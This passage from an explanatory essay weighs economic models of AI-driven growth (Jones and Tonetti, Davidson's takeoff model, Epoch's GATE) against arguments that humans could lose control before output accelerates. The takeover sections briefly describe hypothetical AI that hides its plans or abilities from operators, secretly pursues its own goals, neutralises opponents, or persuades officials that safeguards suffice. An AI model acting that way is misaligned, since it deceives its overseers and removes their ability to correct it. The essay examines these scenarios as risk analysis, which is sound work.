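The third step relies on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds only on average, −0.1% is an upper bound for the baseline and 3.6 points is a lower bound for the machines' advantage.

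They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%, because machines would have become extremely good at tasks that hardly cost anything any more. AI's share collapses in the worked example for the same reason.

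The figure for individual industries is usually lower. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 20% of TFP growth in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. Freezing it in 1950 would have eliminated 28% of TFP growth in agriculture. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

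The 87% estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A figure of 134% would mean that productivity would have declined without new automation. All three figures support the claim that automation mattered a great deal. ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks is a bigger source of doubt. If the true rate were half as high, the machines' advantage over people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, and most of the growth would come from the baseline. An error of that size is quite possible, because a language model had to judge how much of each task machines were doing in 1957.

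### The simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next add the technological and economic feedback loops to their model, with machines taking over tasks in research as well as production. They run it with two sets of numbers.

In the version based on the whole private business sector, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant.

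The faster version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a higher growth figure of 13% by 2040. Underlying US growth has not been 4.2%, so the scenario is more useful for showing how long an explosion might take than for predicting its date.

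The results depend on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a number, Φ, that combines the returns to research with the effect of better machines on output. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

long-run growth rate = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

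Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry version and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 0.95 × 1%/0.05, or 19% a year. So even the scenario that Jones and Tonetti call a continuation of historical patterns ends with output doubling every four years, though getting there takes more than a century because Φ is so close to 1.

Small changes in σ can move Φ across the threshold for explosive growth. In their January 2026 slides, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, enough for an explosion, but in a simplified version of the calculation, infinite income was still 178 years away. Output in the January draft was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, compared with about 3% and 13% in the March draft. The two drafts therefore have similar projections for the next few decades despite very different ones for the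 distant future.

That stability holds only while automation proceeds at about its historical rate. With the computer-industry numbers, income per person more than doubles relative to trend by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes the 4% figure as an example of how far economists are from AI researchers, and attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti keep σ at 0.3 in both of their March scenarios and still get very different outcomes, so the rate at which machines improve, and therefore take over tasks, matters at least as much as weak links.

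### Adoption lags

Firms in the model switch to machines as soon as the machines are cheaper, so none of the delay in these simulations comes directly from slow adoption. Real firms have to find out that the technology works, buy it, train their staff and often redesign the whole process around it.

Electricity is the usual example. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. At first, many factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Jones says computers also changed the economy over about fifty years.

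Reorganising can lower productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns 5 of them to spend a year redesigning how it uses AI. The firm sells 5% less that year with the same number of employees, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. If the new process then makes everyone 15% more productive, the gain more than makes up for the loss. Economists call this a productivity J-curve. If many firms reorganise at once, economy-wide productivity could dip just as AI is becoming more useful, partly because official statistics miss much of the value of the reorganisation.

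Weak links limit how much AI can raise output, while lags determine how long the economy takes to get that gain. Suppose AI would raise output by 25%, the ceiling in the worked example, if every firm used it fully. If firms adopt it gradually over 25 years, AI adds about 0.9% a year to output. If they take five years, it adds about 4.6% a year.

A delay in adopting AI doesn't by itself make economic change gradual. If every firm adopted AI ten years after its invention, output would jump just as sharply as it would have without the delay. Gradual change requires firms to adopt AI at different times, or to learn to use it a little better each year.

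Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. In their view, even if methods improve very quickly, there is a limit to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes could be dangerous, because organisations need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

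Evidence from current AI use is consistent with this view. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, reports large but widely varying gains from AI on individual tasks. Firm-level and labour-market studies show that these gains don't automatically lead to higher measured productivity or wages. Adoption is uneven, and much depends on what else firms invest in. But weak links would also make gains on individual tasks larger than gains for whole firms, so we can't tell from this gap which mechanism is responsible.

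Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns against reading much into any early results. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, and firms have used large language models only briefly. If AI follows the same pattern, weak growth today can't show that its eventual effect will be small.

Some of economists' examples of slow change combine different causes. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles. For much of that time the cars couldn't handle ordinary traffic, so this is mainly evidence that the technology itself developed slowly. Jones also notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones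 attributes this to weak links, because radiologists do more than read scans. Slow adoption by hospitals could also have contributed.

Jones and Tonetti's historical numbers may also reflect adoption lags. In their published instructions, they told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task. Their automation rate therefore measures firms' actual use of machines, which depends on both how quickly machines improved and how slowly firms adopted them. If firms adopt AI faster than they adopted tractors and computers, the historical rate will be too low for AI, even if weak links limit growth just as much.

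Firms may adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, because electrification required new wiring and often new buildings, while many firms can start using a new AI system over the internet. AI might also help firms reorganise by writing the software that connects it to their records or by training their staff. Hospitals, courts and businesses that have to build physical equipment may still take a long time. It would be a mistake to apply electricity's fifty-year timeline directly to AI, or to assume that a system affects output as soon as it is released.

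### McCluskey's objection

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones speak at the Manifest conference and thinks even Jones's fastest scenario is far too slow. In that scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while McCluskey expects at least 30% by then.

McCluskey objects that Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks and extrapolates the historical trend in how fast machines take them over. Under that trend, people keep doing many of the tasks for decades. He argues that AI crossed an important threshold about ten years ago, when researchers moved from systems that did one thing to systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. The effect of that change would be hard to see in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry.

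Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around the same time, and he thinks the main obstacle is now fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

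His evidence is much stronger for work on computers than for physical work. He relies on the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, and claims that this trend will extend to physical tasks. He also cites research in which better software helped robots handle objects despite imperfect hardware. Neither the trend nor the research shows how quickly companies could build and maintain enough robots to replace people across the economy.

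The fixed list of tasks is probably less important than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this objection by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. They also point out that if every task is necessary, adding a new one could reduce output. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of the model in which inventors create new products with new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions, though they leave that version for future research.

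A fixed list of tasks can still mislead if firms find ways to avoid a difficult task altogether. A company that can't automate the rewiring of old buildings might put up new ones designed for robots to wire. Rewiring was necessary only as long as the company used the old buildings. AI could remove weak links this way without ever becoming good at those tasks, and the historical estimates of σ may not capture how far firms could redesign production over several decades.

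Most of McCluskey's disagreement with Jones is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. He says that Jones's model should produce his growth forecast if given his assumptions, and he expects σ to stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti would presumably agree about the direction, because growth in their model also explodes once machines do everything. McCluskey still expects other weak links after 2030, such as limited energy, so full automation would not necessarily make growth unlimited.

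In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income stays stable, automation raises growth in output per worker by about the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. The fastest rate Jones and Tonetti measured in any industry was just over 4%, in computers, and the average for private business was 1.7%. They did find that automation in the software industry was speeding up. Estimates of the automation rate since 2023 would help settle this disagreement more than another increase in benchmark scores would.

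## The view that control could shift before output grows

Slow growth in output gives people time to adapt to AI only if they stay in control while they adapt. The growth models described so far have no variable for control. They can show output rising by 2% a year while AI improves quickly, but not whether one government, company or AI system is gaining power over everyone else.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that output is a poor guide to the dangers of AI. He thinks people could lose control years before world output starts to grow faster, so normal GDP growth would be no reason to feel safe.

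### The point of no return

Kokotajlo wants forecasters to predict what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He gives three examples in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written two months earlier. In one, a developer has built AGI but not released it, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems already make so much money that political opposition to slowing their development is too strong. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously.

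A point of no return may lead to a concentrated takeover but is not the same thing, since nobody has taken over the world in any of these examples. In the second example, AI is already beginning to speed up the economy, and people can't stop it partly because of the money it makes.

Such a point would be hard to date exactly. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. GDP is easier to track because statisticians publish it every quarter, but he thinks it measures the wrong thing.

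### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo begins with the premise that if growth accelerates sharply in the next twenty years, AI will be the cause. He doubts that fusion power, space mining or 3D printing could cause this in that time. He likens predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

Advances in AI would also cause the point of no return. But the abilities that threaten people's control may not be the ones that raise output, and each set of abilities takes time to have its effect:

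date output accelerates = date AI can raise output + time needed to deploy it

date of no return = date AI can threaten control + time needed for it to do so

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2030 but takes six years to deploy. AI that could threaten people's control arrives in 2033 and takes only one year to do so. Control then shifts in 2034 and output accelerates in 2036, even though the economically useful AI came three years earlier. If deployment took two years instead of six, output would accelerate in 2032 and give people some warning before control shifted.

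Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two dates to be close together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. This is a good reason not to rely on output alone, but it doesn't show which date comes first, and he acknowledges that output could accelerate years before the point of no return. In a later review of the essay, he says control will probably shift first, but that claim requires further evidence about the abilities and delays.

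The two dates would be closer if the same general abilities made AI useful in factories and dangerous in politics. Christiano leans toward thinking they would. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he thought it unlikely that a technology would help with general problem-solving but not with the things people already do with machine learning.

Kokotajlo answers that if all the important abilities arrive together, AI will go from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and then to doing everything well and cheaply. He thinks this makes a fast takeoff in abilities more likely, which would leave little time for output to grow. But abilities could arrive together and still improve slowly. If AI spent five years doing everything badly and expensively, firms would have time to find the uses that were worth the cost.

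### Routes to an early shift

Political and military change can be faster than industrial change. Companies may have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms before the world economy accelerates. Kokotajlo points out that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that existing safeguards were good enough, and many respected people would probably be telling them so already.

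New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. AI can't replace most workers until it is cheaper than they are, but a single system advising a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. That is $365 million a year, less than 0.001% of world output, so even a system with enormous political influence could have almost no effect on GDP.

Governments and companies might also keep their best AI to themselves. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which most of the world's best AI research is not for sale. The technology could accelerate growth, but its owners prefer to keep the advantage, as Hanson's imaginary company UberTool does.

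AI research could also move too fast for the economy to keep up. If a new system takes three years to deploy widely and a better one appears every six months, researchers will have built six more generations by the time the first affects output. One of those might quickly threaten people's control. Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy each generation before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

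### European conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's main historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks that by then people elsewhere could do little to prevent European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't really take off until about 1850.

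The growth figures support him less than this suggests. In De Long's series, world output grew by about 0.1% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.27% between 1500 and 1700, so growth more than doubled during the period of conquest, though from a very low level. But output also grew by 0.27% a year in the fifteenth century, when Europe was recovering from the Black Death, so someone living in 1600 might not have thought the faster growth was new.

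The change is clearer in Britain, one of the conquering countries. Its population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Population is only a rough substitute for output, but the two moved fairly closely together when living standards changed slowly. Christiano used figures like these to argue that growth was already unusual by 1700. He thought the modern equivalent would be US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers becoming sure only at the end that something had changed. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought.

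The date of European conquest is also uncertain. Britain took control of most of India after 1757, and European powers divided up most of Africa after 1880. In the Americas, smallpox killed enormous numbers of people and the Spanish had many local allies, so conquest there didn't depend on technology alone. European expansion is still a reasonable example of power shifting before rapid growth became obvious, but a weaker example of power shifting before growth accelerated at all.

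### Five criteria instead of output

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what people can still do about AI, using five conditions in the period before the first likely point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- **Diversity of systems:** the important AI systems differ from one another and are not all adapted from the same model.
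- **Awareness of risk:** many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- **Many leading actors:** a large number of projects contribute to AI progress.
- **General upheaval:** many important things change quickly, and new technology has made the strategic situation different from what people expected.

The more of these conditions that hold, the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo admits that the definition is imprecise but would rather work on measuring the right things than measure the wrong thing precisely. Some of the conditions can also hold while others fail. For example, a dozen companies might compete closely while all building on the same model, so that a single hidden flaw affected all their systems.

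It is hard in practice to decide which years to judge. The relevant period ends at a point of no return, so nobody can be sure it has begun until they know roughly when it will end. Forecasters can track the five conditions continuously, but they can't wait until the period is over to assess them.

### Slow takeoff with sudden growth, and the reverse

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios to show that his criteria can disagree with Christiano's. The first is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's criteria. AI improves steadily, many companies make money from it, smaller failures have alarmed people, and no single project dominates. But new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Researchers then build an AGI that secretly has its own goals, and it needs much less time than that to neutralise its opponents. Soon afterwards AI research accelerates enormously. By the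 time companies have deployed the robots and self-driving cars invented years earlier, far more powerful technology exists as well. Output growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without spending time at 30%.

Christiano would call this a fast takeoff, because no four-year doubling of output comes first. A forecaster who relied on output would have missed years of visible warnings.

The other scenario is fast by Kokotajlo's criteria. A government works with a leading technology company, takes over the country's main computing centres and uses them to build one enormous AGI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking and is worse than people at handling objects, but it is good enough at predicting human behaviour to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return passes quickly. Output then accelerates gradually, because the AGI is too expensive for most jobs and still faces restrictions and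 shortages of computing power. To compete with someone who earns $50 an hour, it would have to become 200 times cheaper, which would take almost eight years if its cost halved every year.

In this case a four-year doubling does come first, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But the gradual growth comes too late to serve as a warning. Neither scenario is a forecast, and Kokotajlo expects the two definitions to agree more often than chance. He doesn't estimate how much more often, and a forecaster would need that estimate before abandoning output as a measure.

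### Yudkowsky's sudden end

Yudkowsky's position is more extreme. Christiano's essay described supporters of fast takeoff as expecting growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected everyone to die before economists could observe such growth: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was recalling the 5% from memory, and Christiano put recent world growth at 3–4%.

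Part of his reason is that he expects regulation to keep much of the weaker AI out of use. He argues that governments could already raise output greatly by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they don't. He says researchers can design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI system that designed one in an hour would barely help. He therefore expects AI to have little effect on GDP until it is powerful enough to bypass governments altogether. In his view, the company whose AI ends the world might also have the technology for a truly self-driving car, with regulatory approval still a few years away.

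He also argues that smooth improvements in technology can have sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, the number of neutrons grows or shrinks depending on how many new ones each neutron produces on average. Starting from a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leads to about 22 billion. AI that can improve itself might have a similar threshold.

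Another threshold could come from an AI system's incentives. A system that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because the operators might discover the other 5%. A slightly better system that was certain it could hide all its plans might act on them at once, so a small gain in ability could completely change how the system behaves.

These examples show that a sudden change is possible, but not that it is likely. The reactor example also suggests that there could be earlier signs. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 counted neutrons as they added each layer, and could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. They could not have predicted this from the reactor's useful power output, which was practically zero. If AI has a similar threshold, direct tests of its abilities might show that the threshold is near even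 when GDP does not, unless the AI is hiding those abilities.

The drawback of Yudkowsky's view is that economic data can hardly ever confirm it. When he and Christiano discussed betting on Christiano's test of 10% world growth in a year, Christiano pointed out that "you don't get to win until doom". Evidence against Yudkowsky's view could come earlier. He agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would make Christiano's view look more likely, although his own view didn't rule it out.

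Suppose Christiano's view implies a 90% chance of such a year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's implies 10%. If the year came, it would favour Christiano's view by nine to one. But another year of 3% growth would hardly favour Yudkowsky's, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI is much more powerful. Economists who expect weak links and adoption lags to hold growth back would also predict 3%, without expecting a catastrophe.

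Kokotajlo's argument has a similar problem, since he allows control to shift either before or after output grows. Some parts of the argument are easier to test, because researchers can measure how long companies take to deploy new AI, how quickly it gets cheaper and how long developers keep their best systems private. These measurements would not show when control might shift, but they could make his assumed delays more or less plausible.

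### Whether output tracks military power

The main reply to Kokotajlo is Christiano's reason for choosing output, which is that output also reflects military advantages. If an AI system could give its owner decisive power, a slightly weaker one should have given someone else a large military advantage earlier, which they could have used to stop the leader. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes nobody has a large technical lead and everyone can keep their most powerful AI under control.

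Christiano's view has some historical support. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, says that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often mattered more to the balance of power than specific weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was a clock for commercial navigation that also let European navies reach countries they couldn't previously threaten.

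The same paper casts doubt on Kokotajlo's assumption that military effects come sooner. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the researchers that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. If they take as long as companies to reorganise around AI, the military delay may be no shorter than the economic one.

But Pruet and colleagues also describe a case in which military power could change with little effect on output. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress in ten years. Submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, so better sensors could upset the nuclear balance while adding almost nothing to GDP.

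Nuclear weapons also make a quick military victory much harder. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, her guests argue that a country can't test a first strike on its actual target, so even with much better AI it would struggle to be confident of success. Destroying 95% of an opponent's 1,000 warheads would still leave 50. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would let one nuclear power quickly defeat another, but nuclear weapons do little to prevent an AI system or company from gaining influence inside a government.

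Forecasters could also replace world output with the output of the leading country. Kokotajlo agrees that this is better, because growth will presumably accelerate in a few countries first. The change helps most when the leader is small. If a country with 2% of world output grew by 20% a year and everyone else grew by 2.5%, world growth would rise only to 2.85%. If the leader had 25% of world output, world growth would reach about 6.9%, which would be hard to miss. National GDP still doesn't reflect technology that its owners don't use or sell. Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a much better measure than world GDP, since investors can respond before sales rise, but he thinks many of his objections still apply.

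### When a general speed-up ends in concentration

Control could also shift after growth has accelerated. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one actor could gain enough power to dominate the world even if AI progress was gradual. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough for such dominance since the Industrial Revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

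He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose researchers produce 10 important ideas a year and the leading company has 30 that nobody else knows, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then produces 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. The lead needed for dominance may have shrunk tenfold, but the company's own lead has too.

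If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same number of years ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, everyone benefits from them and the lead in years shrinks. He concluded that his original argument was wrong. However, he still thought a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain decisive power.

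The comparison with cars also explains how one country could come to dominate through growth alone. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, one year behind. When output doubles every ten years, the leader's economy is 7% larger than the rival's. When output doubles every year, it is twice as large, and when output doubles every month, it is about 4,000 times as large. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this kind of accelerating growth as a route to dominance that requires no attack and breaks no international rules. It leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Rivals might also narrow the one-year gap by copying the leader's technology.

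Christiano agrees that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism, with help from its AI. So even if Christiano is right that output will accelerate first, a few people or AI systems could still end up in control.

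## Whether AI progress needs the wider economy to pay for it

Anyone who wants to build more powerful AI, whether for profit or for control, has to pay for chips, electricity and researchers. The money comes out of what the economy produces:

spending on AI = AI's share of output × output

While AI's share of output is small, spending on AI can grow much faster than output. Suppose AI spending is 0.5% of output and grows by 80% a year, while output grows by 3%. AI spending would reach 10% of output in a little over five years. If people won't spend a larger share than that on AI, spending can then grow only as fast as output. Any AI progress that depends on rising spending would slow down, unless AI had already made output grow faster.

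Fast AI progress alongside gradual economic change might therefore be possible for only a few years. Two growth models include this link between economic output and AI funding, but they differ on how soon it matters.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks to readily doing all of them. As Davidson (2023) explains in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the model measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run, the process in which an AI system learns from data:

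effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as good, the same training needs half as many calculations. If all three factors double, effective compute rises eightfold.

Davidson's best guess is that AI that can readily do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. The evidence for this is weak, and he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would take about 90,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 100 times as much. If the hardest tasks require AI to learn from work that takes months, it could need over 100,000 times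 as much.

The model then estimates how fast each factor grows. Investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, and they invest much more. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

Output growth contributes very little to the growth in spending on AI training. If output growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow only about 4 percentage points faster. Most of the extra money comes from giving AI a larger share of existing output. The model stops raising that share once the largest training run costs about 1% of world output, but in most simulations AI can do every cognitive task before then. So in this model, the economy can usually pay for AI's progress to that point without first growing much faster.

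### Ability and use in the model

Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median time for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% was about three years. One simulation in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5. (An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years.) He also calculated how long this would take with parts of the model removed.

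| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple model, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and production | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of assumptions | 3 |

Davidson describes the simple model as roughly what would happen if companies used their AI systems only for demonstrations. AI still reaches 100% of tasks but takes considerably longer. In his best-guess scenario, AI's help could save at most the seven years between the second and third rows. Part of that saving doesn't depend on the wider economy, because AI companies can use AI in their own research before anyone else adopts it.

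Davidson's measure counts the tasks that AI could "readily" do, including those nobody uses it for yet. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects the share of tasks AI could readily do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years. He expects the share people actually use AI for to take around ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, provided the AI does what people intend.

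The model doesn't include that delay. Output rises as soon as AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, so the extra income arrives too early. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. If firms took a decade to adopt it, AI companies would have to rely on investors' money for most of the takeoff.

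Davidson still thinks large revenues will probably come before the most dangerous abilities. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will become able to disempower humanity while its economic impact is below $3 trillion a year. One reason is that $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI that could disempower humanity to be able to do well over 60%.

### How GATE connects AI to output

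Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released a more ambitious model in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) (the name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) follows money around a loop:

1. Part of world output goes into chips and into research on better chips and algorithms.
2. The chips and algorithms together determine how much effective compute is available.
3. Some of it goes into training, which increases the number of tasks AI can do. The rest runs copies of the AI, which act as "digital workers".
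4. People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round.

GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand quickly. A new chip factory takes around two years to build, for example, and only a few companies make the equipment for it. A simplified version of the formula is

cost multiple = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χ × x)

Here x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of what already exists, and χ controls how steeply costs rise. With χ at 3, adding 10% costs about 1.1 times as much per chip as it would without bottlenecks, adding 100% costs 2.3 times as much, and adding 200% costs 4.3 times as much. So a sudden tripling of the AI budget buys much less than three times the computing power.

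Chips also wear out or become obsolete, at about 30% a year in GATE. If everyone stopped buying them, only about a third of today's computing power would be left after three years. AI companies therefore need a large income just to keep running the systems they have.

### The 23% forecast

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, confirm the figure in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) but consider it extremely unlikely. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, on their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance at around one in a thousand. World growth has recently averaged about 3% a year, according to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025). If growth in 2026 is close to that average, it would have to rise by about 20 percentage points in a single year to reach 23%.

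The model's investment figures already don't match actual spending. In the model, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four biggest investors in AI data centres, spent about $410 billion that year on all their buildings and equipment. The model's figure is about sixty times larger, and other companies and governments invested far too little in AI to make up the difference.

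Part of the reason is that a single benevolent planner makes all the decisions in GATE and knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner is willing to give up a great deal now to automate their work sooner. Real investors don't know whether automation will work or how much of the benefit they would keep. But when Potlogea and Ho add both doubts to the model, AI's share of output falls only from 24% to about 15%. They can't identify the main cause of the remaining gap.

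Epoch AI says in its guide to GATE that the model's results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own predictions. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. It also leaves out robots, shortages of training data and the time firms take to adopt AI, which would make growth slower.

Even so, Potlogea and Ho ended up thinking that AI could speed up growth more easily than they had expected. In the default version, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: uncertain investors, investors who capture only part of the benefit of research, and displaced workers who can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. They concluded that neither sceptics of explosive growth nor believers in it have good grounds for confidence.

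The choice of σ makes this result less surprising. Epoch's GATE model has a default equivalent to a σ of about 0.61, compared with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. If AI became infinitely productive at 30% of tasks and people moved to the rest, the economy's total labour input would rise about 2.5-fold with σ at 0.61, but only about 1.7-fold with σ at 0.3. Over five years, that would be growth in labour input of about 20% a year with the higher σ and 11% with the lower. Weak links limit output much less in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model, so GATE is bound to produce faster growth from partial automation.

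In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE and recommends publishing it in an economics journal. He especially likes that, in the model, better chips improve only new equipment, while better software improves every chip already installed. His main criticism is that the model keeps σ fixed. An AI system that helps experienced workers today might later supervise or replace them, so how people and AI depend on each other could change during the period GATE covers. Benzell and Fradkin add that GATE uses the same σ for every pair of tasks, even for trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

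GATE is also poorly suited to testing whether AI can progress much faster than the economy. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that AI software in the model could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. Economic output funds research in GATE, so AI that does research can speed up its own development only by first making the economy richer. When AI and output accelerate together in GATE, that is mostly a result of this funding assumption.

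### The money so far

Actual spending on AI is far below GATE's recommendation, but it is growing quickly. The same four companies plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, almost 80% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of this pays for other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the increase is for data centres and their chips.

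The next table continues that growth rate to 2030. It assumes that output in 2026 is about $31 trillion in the US and about $120 trillion worldwide, and that both grow by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Compared with US output | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4.0% | 1.0% |
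| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.1 trillion | 11% | 3.0% |
| 2030 | $7.3 trillion | 19% | 5.0% |

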